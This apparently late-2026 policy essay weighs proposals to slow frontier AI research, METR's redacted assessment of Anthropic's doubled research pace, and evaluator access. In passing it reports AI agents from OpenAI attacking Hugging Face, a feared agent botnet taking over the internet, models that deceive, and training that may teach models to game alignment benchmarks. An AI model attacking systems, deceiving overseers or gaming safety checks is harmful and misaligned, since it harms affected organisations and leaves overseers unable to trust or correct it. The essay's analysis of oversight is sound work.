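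But employment can stay high until late in the process. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and a company needs a person as long as AI can't do all ten. Someone who judged AI's progress by the number of people in the job would see no change until AI learned the tenth task, and then the job would disappear. Real jobs are less tidy, and companies may invent new tasks for people along the way. Still, one would expect steady employment both if people will remain necessary and if AI has almost finished learning their work.

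Employment is also a poor measure of control. A reviewer who approves 2,400 changes a day without understanding them still counts in the statistics as a worker whom AI has not displaced. Ball did mention the wider loss of human power separately from joblessness, but that loss is much harder to measure, and nobody publishes monthly figures on how many decisions people still make for themselves.

Changes in the labs can also fail to show up in the labor market as a whole. The labs employ a tiny share of workers, so national unemployment would barely move even if AI took over all their research. To decide who should stay in the loop of AI research, it would be more useful to know which decisions at OpenAI still require a person.

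### The person expanded

Ball proposes that, instead of a handover, a person could become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". AI research already tests this idea, because someone with the tenfold uplift Cotra estimates is almost exactly the person Ball describes.

Whether the researcher is expanded in Ball's sense depends on who makes the research decisions. Imagine two researchers who each work with twenty agents and produce ten times as much as before. One picks a question, sees why the third experiment went wrong and drops the approach. The other asks the agents each morning what to do next and agrees to whatever they propose, so this researcher could leave without changing the research. A count of experiments would not show the difference, but only the first researcher is using AI to do more of what they themselves have decided to do.

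People can slide from the first position to the second without choosing to, because each skipped check leaves the researcher knowing less about the project, which makes the next check harder. Ball encouraged his audience "to interrogate the world with new verve and ferocity". That is good advice for an individual, but a lab would need to give its researchers time to follow it.

### Ball's own exception

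Ball acknowledged that he could be wrong, and that it would show if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors. In that case, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window."

This is a serious concession, because it limits the fourth step of his argument. He argues there that people can choose to use AI without giving it control, but in a competitive market the choice isn't entirely theirs. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and one waits a day for a manager to approve each new price while the other lets AI change prices every minute. If customers go to whichever is cheaper, the first firm may lose them even though its manager makes good decisions. Its owners can then drop the approval or accept a smaller business. Both firms can end up handing over control without believing that a handover is inevitable, if each expects the other to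 go ahead.

Labs that compete over research speed face the same pressure, so rejecting the silent consensus would require rules that bind competitors too. Company law offers a small example of such a rule. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI can't sit on the board. But the law can't make directors understand what they approve, and a board that accepted an AI's recommendations at every meeting would still comply.

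An answer to this would have to come from Ball's fifth step, the missing vision for institutions. He was right to call it a gap. In the Crimson's account of his lecture, he described the gap and the attitude people should take, but he didn't describe an institution that would protect a firm or lab that kept people in charge against a rival that didn't.

### Writing as an OpenAI employee

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, wrote in June that Ball would report to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. His team would study the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and the relationship between labs, governments and society. Dina described Ball as a policy operator, not a researcher, and portrayed OpenAI as recruiting as hard for policy as for research. The article presented the appointment as part of OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the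 public.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in what Ball writes. In July, Ball stated that his posts are not OpenAI's views, and there is no reason to doubt him. But readers can't tell from his statement whether his job affects which subjects he avoids, and Ball himself might find that hard to judge.

It also isn't obvious which views would benefit Ball's employer. A company about to sell shares may gain from forecasts of rapid progress, because they make it look valuable. It may also gain from reassurance that people will stay in charge, because that weakens the case for strict rules. A suspicious reader could therefore find a motive for almost anything Ball wrote. It is more informative to compare his views before and after he took the job, and to look for statements his employer would rather he hadn't made.

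His belief in rapid automation passes the first test, since he published it five months before he joined. His worry about very large AI companies also came before the job. The lecture does fairly well on the second test, because Ball said two things in it that no public relations department would have suggested. He told a public audience that his own industry had quietly accepted the sidelining of humanity, and that he despised this. He also predicted worse security incidents, three months after OpenAI's agents had hacked another company.

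The change after July was mostly in his subject. In February he wrote about what the labs were doing to their workforces, and in October he spoke about what society should refuse to give up. The audience may explain some of this, since Harvard's Government department had invited him. But both subjects involve the labs' own plans, which are also what an OpenAI employee has the most reason to be careful about.

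Piper had described those plans six weeks before the lecture, and wrote that the labs still intended to reduce human oversight after the attack on Hugging Face. If that is right, Ball rejects the forfeiture of human primacy but works for a company that is reducing the human role in its most important work.

Ball could reply that letting AI do research is different from letting it govern, and that a society could fully automate its laboratories while elected people kept control of its laws. Medicine already works partly like this, since voters decide how to regulate drugs without understanding the chemistry. But regulators can test a drug without the manufacturer's help, and a drug plays no part in developing the next one. If people at the labs only read reports written by AI, elected governments would be relying on those same reports secondhand.

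A version of Ball's *Biography* from before he worked at OpenAI also lists METR among the groups he advises. Anthropic, the company METR assessed, is one of OpenAI's main competitors. Neither connection makes his judgment of the assessment wrong, but readers should know about both.

Ball's independence would matter less if OpenAI published a list of the research decisions that still require a person and updated it whenever that changed. Readers could then compare the list with what Ball says people should never give up.

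## Calls to slow development and disclose more evidence

In the autumn of 2026, critics and one chief executive called for slower research and the release of evidence that labs treat as trade secrets. A lab would give up almost nothing by listing the decisions that people still make, but it would give up more by meeting these two demands. The demands are linked because outsiders need evidence from inside a lab to check that it has slowed down.

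### Less than a year on a naive extrapolation

In a 9 November response to METR's assessment, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, that there is no clear bottleneck, and that events are running several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He expects progress that fast to go badly and probably to kill everyone. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, because the estimates may be off, bottlenecks may appear, or the results may matter less than people expect. He also thinks the labs could still choose to stop, or other people could stop them.

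The extrapolation depends on acceleration compounding, a condition Cotra had stated explicitly in publishing a similar extrapolation three days earlier. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lab's pace doubled over the past twelve months, and that it doubles again each time the lab makes the same amount of progress. The lab now makes that progress twice as fast, so the next doubling takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. If this continued indefinitely, the intervals would add up to twelve months, so in theory the pace would grow without limit within a year.

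But if each doubling takes one and a half times as much progress as the one before, the next two take nine months and nearly seven months, and the pace becomes unlimited in three years. If each takes twice as much, every doubling lasts a year and the pace never becomes unlimited. METR's headline estimate describes a single change of pace, so it can't show which of these cases is closest to the truth.

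Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and near-full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. This roughly agrees with the other extrapolation, but both use data from Anthropic.

People disagreed about how surprising METR's finding was. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, and pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's finding is somewhat more believable because it exceeded what the team expected.

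The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a new forecast on 10 November. Teige (2026) reports in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* that the group expects automated AI researchers to surpass leading unaided human teams during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This milestone is easier to reach than it sounds because human researchers at the labs already work with AI. A team of people and AI might still beat AI alone after AI surpasses unaided teams.

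METR's figures affect the project's modelling through the contribution of AI. The group's timelines update raised that contribution from 1.2 times the old pace in May to 1.7 times in November. On that change alone, a year of progress at the May pace would take about eight and a half months. Any compounding would bring the forecast date even closer, and the date would move back if METR's guess about AI's share is too high. The forecast is not entirely separate from Cotra's extrapolation, because Cotra thanks two of the project's members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for comments.

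### Who would slow down, and who would check

Labs could stop voluntarily without a new law, but each would have to believe that the others had stopped too. A compulsory stop would require a government with the power to order it. Mowshowitz first asks Congress for information, backing Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company and Amodei know.

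Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, called for public protest. A protest can't slow a lab by itself, so it has to change what executives or legislators are willing to do. The protesters' demands would then shape who slows down, what triggers the slowdown and who inspects it. Congress may soon be more open to such demands. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes legislation as largely stalled under the Republicans, but reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January after midterms in which voters showed they were unhappy about AI. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so he could veto a bill that Congress passes. American protesters also have little influence over Chinese labs, except by pressing their own government to negotiate.

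The most detailed call to slow down came before METR's report. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His other reason for slowing down was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

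Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying the risks of that period's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have relevant behavior to study. He believes one or two extra years before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent them on alignment.

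Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

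The AI Futures Project goes further in *Plan A*, its July recommendation for the United States. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI, so neither has to fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead. Everyone could see nearly anything that one AI researcher could see, such as training code or model designs. If one country disliked an experiment, the two would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

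The table compares three of the proposals. The column for Mowshowitz spells out what stopping would involve.

| | Stopping (Mowshowitz) | Pacing (Amodei) | *Plan A* (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who slows | Frontier labs, by choice or under orders | Frontier companies in democracies first, others by agreement | Labs in the United States and China |
| Trigger | The evidence people already have | Capabilities moving faster than work on safety | A deal between governments, after public alarm has grown |
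| Check | A government, if it gave the order | Evaluators inside each company | Each country's view of the other's research |
| Answer to "rivals would continue" | An order that covers every lab | Legislation, talks with China and controls on chip exports | The main rival signs the deal |

### How much one lab can gain by slowing alone

The objection about rivals is strongest against a company that acts alone, though even then it isn't decisive. Suppose the leading lab is twelve months of progress away from a dangerous capability, measured at the old pace, and a rival is six months further back. The leader moves at twice the old pace and the rival at 1.4 times. If nobody slows, the leader reaches the capability in six months.

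The leader arrives after twelve months if it returns to the old pace, and the rival arrives after about thirteen even if the leader stops completely. Acting alone therefore gains the world at most seven months, less than the one or two years Amodei hopes for, so the rest of his plan matters more than its first step. The estimate may slightly understate the effect of a lone slowdown, because Amodei says that a company at the front accelerates the whole field, and a rival with less to copy might also slow down.

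*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) noted on 25 September that OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. METR then estimated that Anthropic's overall pace in October was still about double what it had been. Both reports can be true, because reinforcement learning is only one part of training and benchmark scores lag behind the work. But an outsider who heard only that a lab had slowed some of its training could easily have concluded that its models were improving more slowly.

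In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November after METR's report, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five main elements. Companies would have to assess their risks, accept tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also pace frontier development and set a speed limit to rule out full recursive self-improvement. That week, Anthropic described the speed limit to a British parliamentary committee as a way to make sure humans stay in the loop of AI development.

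Legislators would have to decide what to limit. They could cap the pace of improvement, but estimates like METR's are too uncertain for a court to tell whether a lab had broken the law. They could instead require a minimum interval between first using a model inside the company and training its successor, which would be easier to check against the dates in company records. Companies might respond by updating one model continuously and never declaring a successor.

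Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are large, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz thinks very fast progress would probably be fatal whoever made it. If he is right, falling behind China is a poor reason to continue. But stopping could leave the technology to less careful developers if Amodei is right that careful ones can make the risks very small.

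Amodei's plan also serves a commercial interest. A limit that binds every company lets the current leaders stay ahead, and Amodei says that coordinated pacing would avoid sacrificing commercial advantage. This is a reason to want someone other than Anthropic to set the limit and inspect the results, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

### What readers of METR's report can't see

METR's assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The comparison below draws on Bot Mutiny's summary of that table and on other accounts of the report. The last column is an inference about what each kind of evidence could help settle.

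| Evidence METR saw | What Anthropic let it publish | What it could help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | The AECI trend and METR's estimates from it | How large the speed-up is |
| Interviews and staff polls | Some remarks and results | Which parts of research AI helps with |
| Key intermediate measures | A general description | Whether training itself has improved faster |
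| Estimates of algorithmic progress | A general description | Whether better methods explain the speed-up |
| Bottlenecks | The conclusion that METR saw no strong ones | Whether the pace can keep rising |
| Forecasts for a future model | A general description | How much warning people will have |

The published evidence is strongest on the size of the speed-up, though it still leaves a wide range. It is much weaker on what determines whether Mowshowitz's extrapolation will hold. Estimates of algorithmic progress would also directly test Cotra's argument that Anthropic must be finding better methods two to three times as fast.

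Staff accounts of the speed-up differ. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one researcher described trying far more ideas now that each no longer takes a day or two to implement. Another named hiring as probably the biggest factor. The twelvefold figure for personal productivity came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack. Brinsa also reports that METR's team was not unanimous about the doubled pace. Readers can't assess the disagreement because they don't have the evidence the team was arguing about.

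Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions. According to Brinsa, he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but considered the details commercially sensitive and thought competitors could use them to speed up their own research. For anyone who wants AI to slow down, the risk of helping competitors is a serious reason to redact. If a chart showed which phase of training had produced most of the gains, a competitor would know where to use its computing power, even if the chart contained no code.

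The argument is weaker for figures that reveal only a rate. If Anthropic had published that its algorithmic progress was, say, 2.4 times as fast as before, competitors would have learned little about how to achieve the improvement. They already knew from the 1.9 figure that improvement was possible. Anthropic could also release older figures after a delay, when competitors had less to gain from them. But METR warned that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing sensitive information, so it may be harder than this example suggests to separate figures that reveal only a rate from those that reveal a method.

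Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. In a reply of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White wrote that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that withholding the evidence makes METR's work hard to verify. White called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

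The refusal goes further than the argument about competitors requires, because a committee can read documents in private and its members don't train models. Anthropic may fear leaks, or requests from many other parliaments. But if it won't share the evidence with either the public or elected representatives, voters have to rely on an evaluator whose access depends on the company.

### A factor just below two

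Much can depend on small choices of words in Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors on 14 August, along with the company's statement that Claude now wrote a large majority of the code merged into its products.

METR read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator, a measure that should change before the models' scores do, implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have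 been more informative than "less than two."

The public sentence was literally consistent with both figures, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the gap is only 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind, and the company's policy attaches consequences to the number 2. Readers of the public report would reasonably have thought that Anthropic was clearly below its threshold, while readers of the private one would have thought that it might already have crossed it.

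METR drew that second conclusion about the models of 15 July, while agreeing with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. These judgments are consistent because the threshold is an early warning. It concerns how fast models are improving, and a fast-improving model can still be too weak, or too well guarded, to cause a disaster. If Anthropic crossed the threshold while the danger was low, the warning came when it was supposed to, though it would have been more useful if the public had heard it in August.

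METR had already disagreed with Anthropic on the subject in May, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the staff survey and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. By autumn, METR thought something close to this had happened.

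### The terms on which evaluators work

METR could compare the two versions of the August report only because Anthropic let it see both. The rules for such access have changed quickly, and formal rights have not reliably predicted how much a company would remove.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That report concerned the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies, which a company can describe without explaining how it trains its models. Evidence about why research is speeding up would reveal much more about the research itself.

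*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under stricter terms. Anthropic could veto the whole review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the assessment of its research pace.

Anthropic's 15 October update on independent evaluators set new terms for six METR staff, who have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic likened them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI described its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each have access within an agreed scope.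 They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Engagement | What evaluators could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction; it used neither |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November | Internal data and interviews, subject to refusal | Redaction of anything non-public; it removed most of the best evidence |
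| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, from October | Employee-like access | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Four groups embedded at OpenAI, from November | Material within an agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information, requests for delay |

If Anthropic counts any figure about algorithmic progress as a "narrow" matter, a report under the new terms could have the same gaps as the November assessment. But METR has the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed. The public learned that so much was missing from the November assessment only because METR had that right.

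Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify any commitment to slow down, which would require better access than METR had in the autumn. A lab could honour such a commitment by moving computing power from capabilities to safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check. Without that information, an evaluator has to take a lab's word on whether it is using the extra time for safety.

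### Can access replace public evidence?

Unlike readers of published evidence, evaluators inside a company can ask a researcher what a strange number means, see a model months before its release, and notice when a public statement is more reassuring than a private one. They can also read about a new training method without the company having to reveal it to every other lab. If Anthropic would otherwise show its evidence to nobody, a report with most of the evidence missing is much better than none. Mowshowitz roughly agrees. He would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if the report couldn't have been published without them.

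Banking gives Amodei's argument some support. Examiners see confidential accounts that the public usually doesn't, and people still keep their money in banks. But bank examiners work for the state, which can compel a bank to hand over its records and punish it for refusing. METR works by invitation, and a company can decline to invite it back. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

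Examiners also work from established accounting rules. Cotra argued in September that AI has nothing comparable. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A company may report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but its training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra therefore thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and that people can't develop safety standards while they have to rely on judgments they can't inspect.

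The case of the doubled pace supports Cotra. When experts can't agree how to read evidence, other researchers are more likely to notice a reading that the first group missed. nostalgebraist found an alternative explanation of Anthropic's speed-up by splitting Epoch's public index by company, but nobody can do the same with figures that only METR has seen. The rival interpretations of METR's redacted evidence are therefore a reason to publish it, though a company could cite them as a reason to keep it private, since publication would not settle the dispute.

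METR says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and it does not present its access as a substitute for public knowledge. Its featured work includes *A proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks*. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Cotra, who spent months on a process to inform the public about this risk at several companies, would support as much transparency as in *Plan A*, but stresses that these views are personal.

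Total transparency would be dangerous without the rest of *Plan A*. If Anthropic published its methods now, competitors could use them, which would speed up the race. If a deal let governments ban dangerous experiments, the same disclosure would help them decide what to ban. So Anthropic's reason for secrecy is strongest while labs are racing, and would be much weaker under the limits that Amodei proposes.

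Until such limits exist, a second evaluator could work from the same evidence without seeing METR's conclusions. If the two groups reached similar estimates, readers would have more reason to trust them, and Anthropic would have revealed nothing more to its competitors. If one group found a 1.3x speed-up and the other 2.5x, the public would learn how much the estimate depended on who read the files. Both groups would still need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence, unless Congress issued the subpoena that Piper and Mowshowitz want.
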